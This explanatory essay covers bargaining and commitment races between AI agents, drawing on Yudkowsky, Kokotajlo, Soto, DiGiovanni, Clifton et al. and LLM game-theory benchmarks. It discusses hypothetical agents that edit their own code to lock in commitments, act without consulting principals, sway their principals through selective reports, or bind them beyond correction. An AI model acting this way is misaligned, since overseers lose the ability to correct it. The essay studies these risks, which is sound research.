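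One reader replied that each side should get what the *other* side thinks it deserves, which here means 11 for you and 12 for the other side. Both would do better than with 10 and 11. But under this rule, your idea of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so you could cut its share without reducing your own, and nobody has a reason to be generous. Under Yudkowsky's version, each step away from fairness lowers the payoff of the side that takes it.

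The wiki page *Ultimatum game* applies a later, randomized form of the idea to a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that accepted everything would receive terrible offers, but one that rejected everything below its idea of a fair share would get nothing from a proposer whose idea differed by one cent. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better by being fair.

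In the patent dispute, suppose that B's agent considers a 50–50 split fair and that A's agent offers B 40 and keeps 60. If B's agent accepts with probability *q*, A expects

60*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 30*q*.

A's expected payoff from the unfair offer is less than 50 if *q*, the probability that B accepts it, is below 2/3. At 65 percent, A expects 49.5 and therefore gains nothing by making the offer. B expects 36.5, which is better than the 30 it would get by always refusing. In the $10 game, B could accept a 60–40 offer almost 5/6 of the time. B has to accept less often in the patent dispute because A would still get 30 in court after a rejection and so has less to lose.

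The rule applies to binding demands as well as to offers. If B has bound itself to accept nothing below 60, A's agent can give way with a probability just under 2/3, so that B would have done better by asking for 50. In Chicken, if both players swerving is the fair outcome, a player whose opponent is committed to daring should swerve with a probability just under 6/7. The players then collide about one time in seven, and the responding player expects about −0.4 instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving.

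People seem to do something similar with small departures from fairness. According to the *Ultimatum game* page, human responders accepted $5 in 96 percent of cases, $4 in 79 percent and $3 in 45 percent. A proposer would therefore earn an average of $4.80 by offering $5 and $4.74 by offering $4, but only $3.15 by offering $3. People punish offers of $3 more harshly than the rule requires.

Yudkowsky's rule has several drawbacks. Two agents that honestly disagree about fairness still sometimes end up in court. If A sincerely believes it deserves 60 and keeps offering 40, more than a third of these disputes go to trial. The rule also starts from a fair division that somebody has to choose, and according to the wiki page, nobody has formally derived the proposed solution. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the 2013 version by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited,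 but each player's view of what counts as exploitation is still an input.

B's agent must also know what A would get in court, so the rule can fail when that information is private. If a trial cost A only 5, A's conflict payoff would be 45, and a 65 percent chance of acceptance would make the unfair offer worth almost 55 to A. To make the offer unprofitable, B's agent would have to accept it less than a third of the time.

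Once A has made its offer, B's agent would earn more by accepting 40 than by following a rule that might send the companies to court. The rule deters A only if A expects B's agent to follow it anyway. Readers replying to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that recommends the rule for everyday use, point out that this requires communication and reliable commitment, and one adds that a rival might have locked in its offer before hearing about the rule. Another objection is that a fixed refusal to accept less than half gives the proposer just as much reason to be fair. That seems right, so the advantage of using chance is that it saves some deals that would otherwise be lost to honest disagreement.

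### How hard do language models bargain?

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand part of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent.

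Most models were also cautious in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 made the risky choice in less than 9 percent of their decisions. If two such models chose independently, they would collide in less than 1 percent of rounds.

The models differed much more in how often they cooperated in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that cooperated more didn't demand less from each other, so Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive bargaining are separate traits. The evidence for this is incomplete because only 16 models, mostly smaller ones, played each other. The most cooperative of these, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57 percent of the time. The nine strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, and only once for each combination of game and strategy.

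The experiment also didn't test binding commitments. Most games lasted ten rounds and the models could see the earlier rounds, so a pair whose demands clashed could adjust in the next one. No model had a principal whose interests it was supposed to defend. If a company told its agent to get as much as possible, the agent might demand much more.

Even if agents kept bargaining this gently, their caution could lead others to bargain harder. A loyal agent that expects its rival to demand 35 should demand 65. In the version of Chicken above, it should dare if it expects its rival to dare less than 9 percent of the time. A company could learn these averages from published tests and train its agent to exploit them. If its competitor did the same, both agents would demand 65.

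## What is a commitment race, and would capable agents avoid one?

In the clashes described so far, each agent chose its demand without seeing the other's. If one agent can commit visibly while the other is still deciding, it has an advantage, so both will want to commit first. A commitment race is a contest in which each party gains by committing before the other, and so commits too early. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*, but stressed that he held its claims only weakly.

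### Why it pays to be first

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. In the game of Chicken from the last section, if B throws its steering wheel out of the window while A is watching, A swerves even though B created the danger on purpose, because swerving gets A 1 instead of −9. B gets 5.

Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Reputation usually discourages giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money once can expect to lose it again. But he thinks reputation may matter too little when the stakes are very high, or when an agent doesn't expect to meet others who would exploit its weakness.

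An agent can gain the advantage of committing first even if it commits later, as long as its rival foresees that commitment before making its own. Suppose A's agent is capable enough to work out on Monday what B's agent will decide on Tuesday. If it finds that B's agent will demand 65 for the patent whatever A's agent does, its best response is to ask for 35. B's agent gets the 65 although it committed later and knew nothing about A's agent, so knowing more about a rival is not always an advantage.

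### The cost of looking first

Suppose A must either commit to daring now, without knowing whether B has committed, or wait. If A waits, it expects B to commit first, which leaves A with 1. If B hasn't committed yet, it will see A's commitment and yield. When *r* is the chance that B hasn't committed, committing blind is worth

5*r* − 9(1 − *r*) = 14*r* − 9,

which is more than 1 whenever *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If each agent puts this chance at 0.8, each expects 2.2 from committing and 1 from waiting. Both commit, and both get −9.

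The same beliefs would not have led to a collision if neither agent could commit first. An agent that thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will dare expects 2.2 from daring and 2.6 from swerving, so it swerves. In the race, swerving looks worse because the agent assumes that a rival who hasn't committed yet soon will, and this fear of being second is enough to cause the collision.

Finding out what B has done can hurt A if B expects A to look. If B had already made its choice and A could look in secret, A would expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, far more than from committing blind. But if B knows that A will look and then yield, B will commit for certain, and A will get 1. Information normally can't harm a decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but it does here because B's choice depends on what A is going to know. Even thinking hard about what B is likely to do can reveal B's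 commitment, so A has a reason to commit before it has thought much.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that both want only to protect themselves. After thinking for a while about game theory, each changes its own code so that it will resist and heavily punish bullies. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war. The patent dispute would be enough to set this off in the version where a regulator limits A to half of the years. A could insist on the half it gets under the Nash rule, and B could refuse to give A more than the third it gets under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both in self-defence.

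Kokotajlo argues that capable agents might not avoid a commitment race even if they see it coming. Agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing earlier, so they may bind themselves while they still know too little to do it well. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AGIs could make devastating commitments more easily, because they could alter their own code, and that some of them might be harder to retaliate against. People mostly can't bind themselves this way, which can be fortunate, as in the case of a friend of his who used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy.

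The race can also start with the principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people another reason to delegate to AI agents. If A's directors can overrule their agent, B can hold out and hope that they back down. Giving up that power improves A's position, but the directors then can't correct a mistaken commitment.

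One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in a game of Chicken could wear a blindfold as a defence, since a commitment influences a rival only if the rival finds out about it. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever one already believes. This seems right, because two blindfolded drivers are back to choosing at the same moment, and they collide if each is confident enough that the other will swerve.

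### Refusing to reward the winner

Yudkowsky objected that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. He would have an agent respond with the randomized rule from the last section. In Chicken, a rival that commits to daring against this rule gets slightly less, on average, than the 3 it could have got if both had swerved. Committing earlier doesn't help the rival, because the response depends on what the rival demands, not on when.

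Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would handle such cases well, but he had doubts about the AGIs that people will actually build. Under standard theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best response to what others have done, which works well in most situations. Developers might build this rule into a system, or a young system might pick it up from its surroundings. The system might then make dangerous commitments before it was able to adopt a better rule.

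The rule also has no general theory behind it. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from one game to a decision procedure. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need, not offering one.

But the rule can slow the race even if only some agents follow it. Take the agent that thinks there is an 80 percent chance its rival hasn't committed. Suppose that a share *s* of uncommitted rivals follow Yudkowsky's rule and will swerve if the agent does. Committing blind is then worth about 2.2 − 1.6*s*, because these rivals make it unprofitable. Waiting is worth 1 + 1.6*s*, because they don't take advantage of an agent that waits. The agent should therefore wait if *s* is above 3/8.

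Kokotajlo later became more optimistic for a similar reason. An agent has a strong incentive to bully others if it is confident they will give in, but bullying mostly leads to fights if many of them have defences against exploitation. People have such defences, partly from evolution and partly from culture, and AGIs might acquire them too. He also suggested that an agent could think in a safer order by studying cooperation in general before considering what any potentially hostile agent might do. He still regarded the problem as one of his highest priorities. His critic in the discussion was less hopeful about learning from people, because they often give in to threats and their governments quite often negotiate with terrorists.

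Even a sound defence against threats can fail if somebody makes a mistake. In a 1984 example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The worker escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, since threatening such a person achieves nothing. Then the bomb's owner forgets about the change and threatens to set it off unless the worker brings him a coconut. The worker ignores the threat, the owner carries it out, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to *become* someone who ignores threats, but still irrational to ignore this one.

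### Deciding as if nothing had happened yet

A more general proposal is that capable agents would not need to hurry to commit, because they would be updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a very good predictor of your behaviour asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

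0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450 dollars.

Most people would therefore like to commit to paying. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so an agent that considers only the world it is now in will refuse. An updateless agent pays even if it never made a commitment.

An agent that can always do what it would have wanted to commit to seems to have no reason to race. It doesn't have to think of every possible threat in advance, because it can wait until it meets a bully, think for as long as it likes, and then respond as if it had committed long ago.

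Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of updatelessness, argues that this only moves the problem to the agent's prior, its beliefs before it learned anything. Suppose A's prior is that there is an 80 percent chance its rival will predict A's policy and adapt to it, and a 20 percent chance its rival will dare no matter what. Always daring then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2. Yielding to anyone who dares has a payoff of 1, because the adaptable rivals will dare too. If these are its only options, an updateless A will always dare, even after learning that this particular rival will never swerve. If B has the same prior, both dare and get −9, the same payoffs as in the race, even though neither agent rushed to commit.

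Soto regards this as a basic trade-off. An agent that lets what it learns about its rival affect its choice can avoid a collision, but others can exploit that. It is harder to exploit if it sticks to the policy its prior recommends, but then it acts on any mistakes in the prior. An agent can also respond to some kinds of information and not others, which allows many intermediate positions, and Soto sees no simple way to choose among them. Greater intelligence may not help much, because an agent that understands more game theory will probably face rivals that do too.

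Yudkowsky disputed this picture of agents that avoid learning. He replied that an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to the information as its earlier self would have chosen. Soto accepts that such an agent doesn't have to avoid information, but points out that it still has to decide, using its early beliefs, which information should affect its actions, and it can get that decision wrong.

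It is also unclear which kind of agent would survive longer. Agents that always dare bet heavily on their priors and may be ruined, like gamblers who stake everything on favourable odds. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) could easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

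### Will capable agents reason alike?

DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He grants that updatelessness could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never thought of another impartial rule for dividing things. But each agent would still have a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's. Two updateless agents are therefore playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they may not share a prior.

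He also examines when a policy like Yudkowsky's would prevent conflict. One possibility is that the rival makes its best response to the policy, which is a fair demand. But an agent that adopts the policy deliberately doesn't make its own best response to the rival's demands, to avoid being exploited. The rival may reason the same way and commit to a large demand. Soto described a further step, in which the rival punishes other ideas of fairness according to how far they are from its own. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid such contests, and would let a rival that insisted on one get nothing. Soto replied that this is possible, but that nobody has shown why it is likely.

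The other possibility is that nearly all capable agents will adopt the fair policy. An agent might expect this if it believes that others reason as it does, so that if it decides to be fair, they will too. In Chicken, two agents that are certain to make the same choice get 3 each if they swerve and −9 each if they don't, so they will swerve.

Even weak similarity between the agents can favour swerving, because a collision is so harmful. An agent that expects its rival to dare 10 percent of the time has an expected payoff of 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving. But if there is more than a 1 in 16 chance that the rival will mirror the agent's choice, and the rival otherwise behaves as expected, swerving is better. This holds only for agents that follow evidential decision theory. An agent that counts only the effects its choice causes would still dare.

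DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will be similar enough. He expects them to converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, but the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in will learn to bargain differently from one that has mostly met stubborn opponents. Agents that accept the same decision theory can also disagree about how to model a situation or which evidence matters. Some may face high-stakes negotiations before they are capable enough to converge.

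Competition may not favour agents that see their choices as linked to those of others. Some writers argue that such agents will do better and gradually replace the rest. DiGiovanni replies that an agent that considers only the causal effects of its choices can get the same benefits by committing in advance, as long as others will see the commitment and respond to it. If a rival makes its demand before it can see that an agent is being fair, the agent's fairness doesn't influence the rival, and it is hard to see why competition would reward fairness.

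He still doesn't predict that most agents will be aggressive. Fair demands are safer because a wider range of opponents will accept them, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he thinks the usual arguments for being *sure* of this don't work. His position seems reasonable, since those arguments all rely on assumptions about agents that nobody has built yet.

### The case that the problem is easy

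*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, makes a more confident claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post is mostly about superintelligences so far apart that they can learn about each other only through simulation. According to its author, such agents can take as long as they like to choose a commitment, provided that they choose before simulating each other and before they have done so much computing that their rivals can no longer simulate them. The author also argues that agents that commit without thinking, which might seem unbeatable, would be too stupid to have any power unless a more intelligent agent had created them.

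This argument is less convincing for agents on Earth. For example, two companies in a patent dispute may face a court date, and each may learn about the other's plans whether it wants to or not.

The post also suggests a way to limit the damage when commitments conflict. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Each loss triggers further destruction until both sides have 47 percent. The extra punishment is meant to deter large demands. Without it, a side could demand 70 percent and, if the other side held firm, end up no worse off than if it had made a modest demand.

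Small overlaps therefore reduce payoffs fairly little, but larger ones reduce them a lot. If both sides demand a share *d* above 50 percent and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3*d*. Demands of 55 percent leave them with 35 each. Demands of 60 percent leave them with 20 each, which is less than the 30 that each company expects from a trial in the patent dispute, and demands of two thirds leave them with nothing. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid such losses.

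A day after publishing the post, its author lowered the estimated chance that the solution works to 75 percent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could refuse to yield in general but make an exception for rivals that had committed before they knew about the exception. This wouldn't encourage rivals that had already taken the exception into account to commit, and it would avoid pointless collisions with the rest. With the numbers used for the updateless agent above, A would get 5 from the 80 percent of rivals that adapt and 1 from the others, or 4.2 on average. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit early and in ignorance will win again, which restarts the race. The author still thought the solution might keep small overlaps from becoming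 disasters.

### A delay before commitments bind

If better reasoning can't be relied on to end the race, agents might instead agree to rules that make hasty commitments less dangerous. One proposal, called Boomerang, gives them time to change their minds. They publish their commitments in a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one arrived. The main rules are as follows:

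- **Delay:** A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed time, such as one minute. Nobody can shorten the delay, because agents would then race to do so.
- **Sealed decisions:** Before the delay ends, each agent files a hidden decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and it reveals the decision only afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent can't frighten its rival by showing that it won't back down.
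- **Order:** An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

Suppose that A commits to daring, and B does the same a second later because it hasn't noticed A's commitment. Without the delay in these rules, both would get −9. With it, B can decide to withdraw if A keeps its commitment. B then gets 1 if A keeps it and 5 if A withdraws, whereas B would get −9 or 5 by insisting on daring. Since A can't see B's decision, B gains nothing by insisting.

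A should keep its commitment if it thinks the chance that B will be stubborn is below 2/7. The threshold was the same in the original race, but there it applied to the chance that B had already committed. Now A has to judge only whether a rival that knows it came second will insist on a collision, which is much easier to be confident about. The delay also helps when the clash is less obvious than in Chicken, since it gives agents time to discover that their commitments are incompatible.

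Another rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. The agent that committed first can make its decision depend on the other agent's later offer, if the other agent allows it, and is free to reject the offer. In the proposal's example, the driver who dares gains 10, and the one who swerves loses 20 because he ruins his car's paint. During the delay, he offers to let both cars stop, to declare publicly that the other driver is braver, and to pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1.

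Under the protocol, both agents still have a reason to race to publish, because the first to do so can expect 5 and the other 1. The aim is to confine the race to publication and keep new ones from starting later. For example, agents might then race to file their sealed decisions, because a quick decision suggests that they don't intend to withdraw. To prevent this, the registry might have to refuse decisions until part of the delay had passed.

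Getting agents to use the registry would probably be the hardest part. An agent that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need a registry, and it can avoid the delay by making that edit before it publishes anything. It could also announce its decision openly and hire a trusted intermediary to file it, which would make the decision believable despite the seal. Some agents might even insist on a collision to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Other participants could penalize anyone who made commitments elsewhere, but each would prefer to leave that burden to the others. The rules would be easier to introduce before agents know which of them is fastest.

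## Which of these failures does alignment leave untouched?

Every agent in the patent dispute has been loyal, and the companies have often ended up in court anyway, so more loyalty wouldn't have prevented those trials. Real agents may also cause conflicts by misunderstanding their principals or negotiating badly, and it is less clear how many of those conflicts would remain if developers solved alignment. Clifton and colleagues argue in their 2022 series that intent alignment isn't enough to prevent conflict between AGIs, although they accept that alignment research might still be the best way to reduce it.

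### Conflict that the principal would not have endorsed

Some principals want conflict. If A's directors would willingly pay to take B to court, an agent that sues B is doing its job, and preventing the trial would require changing what the directors want. Clifton and colleagues set such cases aside because they want to know when changing the *agents* would help. They focus on unendorsed conflict, which the principal would not have endorsed on reflection at the time it deployed the agent.

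Whether a lawsuit counts as endorsed depends on the directors' views when they deployed the agent. Suppose A's agent sends the directors a steady stream of reports about B's bad faith, and after two years they are eager to sue. The lawsuit is still unendorsed if it would have appalled them at deployment. Likewise, if the directors considered the risk of a trial and decided that a tough demand was worth it, their later regret doesn't make the trial unendorsed.

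A conflict can therefore be costly even when each side's principal endorses the choices that led to it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes choices that turn out best from choices that are best given what an agent knows, and suggests that many people who dismiss AGI conflict overlook the difference. When A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's case is weak, a sensible board would approve A's low offer despite the risk of a trial. If B's case is actually strong, B's board would approve of refusing the offer. The companies then go to court, but neither board has reason to complain about its agent.

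A's directors could endorse the gamble, given the agent they had, and still wish they had deployed one that didn't need to gamble. The gamble leaves A with 58 on average and B with 26. If both agents had been able to disclose evidence conditionally, the companies could have shared the 16 that the gamble loses on average, giving A 66 and B 34. The definition doesn't say whether to compare the gamble only with the given agent's other options or also with what a different agent could have achieved. The broader comparison fits the argument better, since Clifton and colleagues treat missing abilities as a cause of unendorsed conflict.

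### Two faults and one safeguard

Clifton and colleagues present their argument as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of faults cause an accident. Intent-aligned agents end up in unendorsed conflict only if an agent lacks a cooperative capability or misunderstands its principal's preferences about conflict, and consulting the principal also fails to prevent the conflict. A cooperative capability is an ability to avoid conflict that is bad by the agent's own standards, when avoiding it is rational.

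Intent alignment concerns only what the agent is trying to do, so it rules out neither a lack of cooperative capability nor a misunderstanding of A. An agent that can't prove it will keep a promise lacks a cooperative capability, however devoted it is to A. So does one that has never considered that B might have a different idea of fairness. An agent might also misunderstand how bad A thinks a trial would be, or how A would want to reason about a difficult bargaining problem.

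A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on consultation as a safeguard. Suppose an agent lacks a necessary capability in 20 percent of disputes and, independently, misunderstands its principal in 10 percent. It then has at least one of these faults in 28 percent of disputes. If every fault would lead to conflict without consultation, and consultation prevents nine in ten of those conflicts, unendorsed conflict follows in 2.8 percent of disputes.

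That calculation assumes that consultation is just as reliable when the agent is making a mistake. But the same time pressure could cause both the mistake and the failed consultation. If consultation fails in the most hurried tenth of disputes, and the agent always makes a mistake in those, the figure rises to 10 percent.

### When asking the principal doesn't help

An aligned agent is trying to do what its principal wants, so it should check with its principal before doing anything as drastic as starting a destructive conflict. Clifton and colleagues agree that it should ask whenever it can, but they describe several situations in which it can't ask or asking wouldn't help.

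An agent may not have time to ask the directors before it acts. In the race to sue, the first company to file chooses a friendly court. Suppose B's agent is about to file. If A's agent files on the same day, A expects 30. If A's agent stops to ask the directors, B files alone and A expects 0. Even a careful agent might file without asking, since the directors would probably have told it to file.

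A principal may also have deliberately given up the power to overrule its agent, to make the agent's commitments more credible. The principal could still have the agent ask before committing, but in a commitment race, that is when a delay hurts the agent most.

Consulting the principal sometimes comes too late to help, because the principal has already locked in the agent's design. Suppose A has deployed an agent that can neither check B's evidence nor prove its own promises. The agent explains the problem and A's directors agree that they would rather settle, but nobody can fix it before the court date.

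Agents may also change their principals' preferences without meaning to, as with the directors who read two years of reports about B's bad faith and would say yes if the agent asked. Every report might even have been accurate, if the agent selected what seemed most relevant to a legal dispute. After a catastrophe, an agent may have no principal able to correct it, and would then continue to act on whatever misunderstanding it had at the time.

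Asking also requires an agent to realise that it has a question, and an agent that is confident it knows how its principal feels about a trial won't ask. Even if it does ask, the directors may know less about bargaining than the agent does. If it asks them which fairness rule the company should insist on, they may well choose the one that gives them the most.

Consultation could still prevent many mistakes. A patent case takes months, and directors can read a settlement offer in an afternoon. The examples are most worrying when agents act quickly, when they can bind their principals irrevocably, or when a single mistake could remove the people who would have corrected it.

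### What alignment changes

Alignment makes an agent more useful to its own principal. Depending on the mechanism of conflict, this can make settlement easier or only make the agent a more determined opponent.

| Mechanism | What alignment changes | What it leaves | What else the parties need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The principal can trust the agent with its secrets | The other side still can't see them, and a loyal agent may have reason to bluff | Evidence the other side can check, and protection against its misuse |
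| Commitment inability | The agent won't break a settlement for its own benefit | Breaking it may still benefit the principal | Contracts that someone enforces, or hardware that binds the agent and controls the assets |
| Incompatible commitments | The agent demands what its principal wants or considers fair | The other principal may disagree, and either agent may misjudge the other | A fallback or mediator that both sides accepted in advance |
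| Commitment race | The agent won't bind its principal to serve its own ends | Committing first still pays | A delay before commitments bind, or responses that don't reward the first to commit |

Most items in the last column require both parties to take part. Company A can align its own agent without B's cooperation, but it can't create a shared mediator or registry alone. Even an ability that one agent has on its own, such as proving which code it runs, is useful only if the other agent can interpret the proof.

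### Would more capable agents cooperate better?

DiGiovanni argues that greater capability should fix some of these failures but not others. This partly accepts the reply to Clifton and colleagues that the missing abilities will arrive on their own, since an agent clever enough to run a company should be clever enough to avoid wasting its money. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on an outcome they would like but need some way to reach it together. In the race to sue, for example, both companies would prefer that neither sues. Greater capability should help here because it lets agents build the devices that make conditional promises believable.

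In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better than conflict, but the agents prefer different ones. The game of Chicken is the simplest case. Each agent's obstacle is the other, which is also becoming more capable. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that progress in capabilities will solve these problems, and argues that skill at solving problems alone, or at collective action, doesn't imply skill at handling commitment races.

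In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about both kinds of problem. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved strategic interaction, matched each to one or more of six simple games, and wrote a story for each match. After a second check that the stories were realistic and fitted their games, 1,535 scenarios remained. In one, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development.

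Fifteen models made the choices for both sides, reading the story from one side's perspective at a time. On average, the two choices gave the highest total payoff in 61 percent of scenarios.

| Game | The difficulty | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to yield | 77% | 36–92% |
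| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to make the same choice, but prefer different ones | 47% | 23–68% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best if both do it, but risky | 57% | 20–85% |
| Coordination | Both only need to make the same choice | 80% | 50–92% |
| No Conflict | None | 100% | 96–100% |

A low score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not necessarily a failure of alignment. In the weapons scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast accelerated and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted limits. The benchmark scores Claude's choice as correct because both states are better off if both accept limits. But in the story, each state does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and a state that limits its weapons while its rival accelerates suffers by far its worst outcome. An agent that serves only its own minister's stated interests should therefore accelerate. When playing itself, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome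 in 98 percent of these scenarios, and Grok did so in 2 percent. If Claude advised one minister and Grok the other, Claude's minister would often lose badly. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss.

The Stag Hunt and Coordination scores are easier to attribute to a lack of cooperative capability, because even a selfish player wants the best joint outcome in those games. But the models couldn't talk to each other, so some failures were unavoidable.

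Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its overall score. GPT-4o scored 76 percent and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 63 percent. The overall score rewards self-sacrifice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this doesn't show that capable models are worse at avoiding conflict that is costly by their own standards. In the Coordination game, where nobody has to sacrifice anything, stronger models mostly did better. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92 percent, while the small Qwen3 8B scored 67 percent. But Qwen3 8B tied for first in the Stag Hunt, where GPT-5.2 scored only 31 percent.

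The models' cooperation also depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of games ending in the best joint outcome fell by 10.6 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. A company may therefore get much less cooperation from its agent if it briefs the agent with a table of profits than if it describes the dispute in words.

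A further experiment shows why the difference between collective action and bargaining matters. The researchers tested six models on scenarios with added text that described a mechanism that might help. Adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the average score from 62 to 93 percent, though some of that gain may come from models following the recommendation in the text. Adding binding contracts raised the score by only 3 points.

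In Chicken, the share of scenarios in which both sides crashed rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with non-binding messages, because models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. Both sides crash when each expects the other to swerve and goes straight. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, learning that the other side will cooperate is a reason to cooperate too.

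A language model wrote these scenarios as one-off stories, and the contracts and mediators existed only as descriptions in the added text. Two people tried to identify the game in each of 30 sampled stories and agreed on 26, so the stories do seem to convey the intended games. The models were also older than the strongest models of late 2026. The results are little help in estimating how often deployed agents would come into conflict, but they don't support the hope that cooperation simply improves with capability.

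### Can the problem wait for better assistants?

A reader of DiGiovanni's post asked why people should work on these problems now. Future AI systems will probably be better at decision theory and bargaining, will see their strategic situation first-hand, and will have strong reasons to find solutions. If they are aligned, they could also do the research for their principals much faster than people can today.

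Clifton and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend giving low priority to questions that assistants can answer later, and instead working out how to use aligned assistants in bargaining. That work might produce a manual for overseers on how to train AI systems to avoid failures of cooperation. The manual might even include instructions to keep the systems from reasoning about some subjects, such as distant superintelligences.

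The case against waiting is mostly about irreversible early decisions. DiGiovanni worries that people will lock bad choices about commitments into early AGIs. For example, a developer might train a system to follow Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands without preparing it for opponents that don't respond as expected. An assistant built a year later might be able to explain the mistake but not undo it. Early AGIs could also face commitment races before they have thought much about the problem, and DiGiovanni considers it complacent to assume that these systems will understand it better than people who have specialised in it.

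Credibility also takes time to build. An agent can't establish a record of keeping its promises, or persuade a rival to accept a new kind of proof, on the day a dispute begins. The plan to wait also depends on having aligned assistants, but Clifton and colleagues point out that AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they are capable enough to help with this research.

Capable agents may not converge on one decision theory, so an aligned agent might also take a risk that is rational by its own standards of reasoning but reckless by its principal's. DiGiovanni suggests, at a minimum, telling aligned systems to be cautious when a decision depends on such standards and they might otherwise act without consulting anyone. He notes that this also requires people who know enough to give a useful answer.

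The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Company A can safely leave a future assistant to work out the best theory of fair division, but it can't put off deciding whether its present agent may bind the company without approval, because it makes that decision by deploying the agent.

### Do the principals need a human judge?

The post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that agents that faithfully serve different people will have conflicting aims, because people's intentions conflict, and that they will act far too quickly for existing human procedures to settle their disputes. It also argues that no AI system can be the final judge, because it wouldn't have the backing of everyone involved. The post concludes that people must run the final mechanism for resolving conflicts, and that only democratic procedures will give it enough support.

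It recommends what it calls societal alignment, in which AI systems adopt values that people have settled on democratically, for example through legislation and court rulings. It also argues that researchers should achieve this *before* intent alignment. Otherwise the first people with powerful intent-aligned agents would gain an advantage over everyone else, and would have a reason to obstruct societal alignment because it would require them to give up that advantage. On this view, solving intent alignment first could make a catastrophe more likely.

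One reader objected that strong enough intent alignment already includes societal alignment, since people who ask for something also want it done without disrupting society. The author replied that many people do want to disrupt society or harm others. Another reader suggested distributing AI systems widely so that no small group could dominate. That might work, but it would also increase the number of parties that have to reach settlements with each other.

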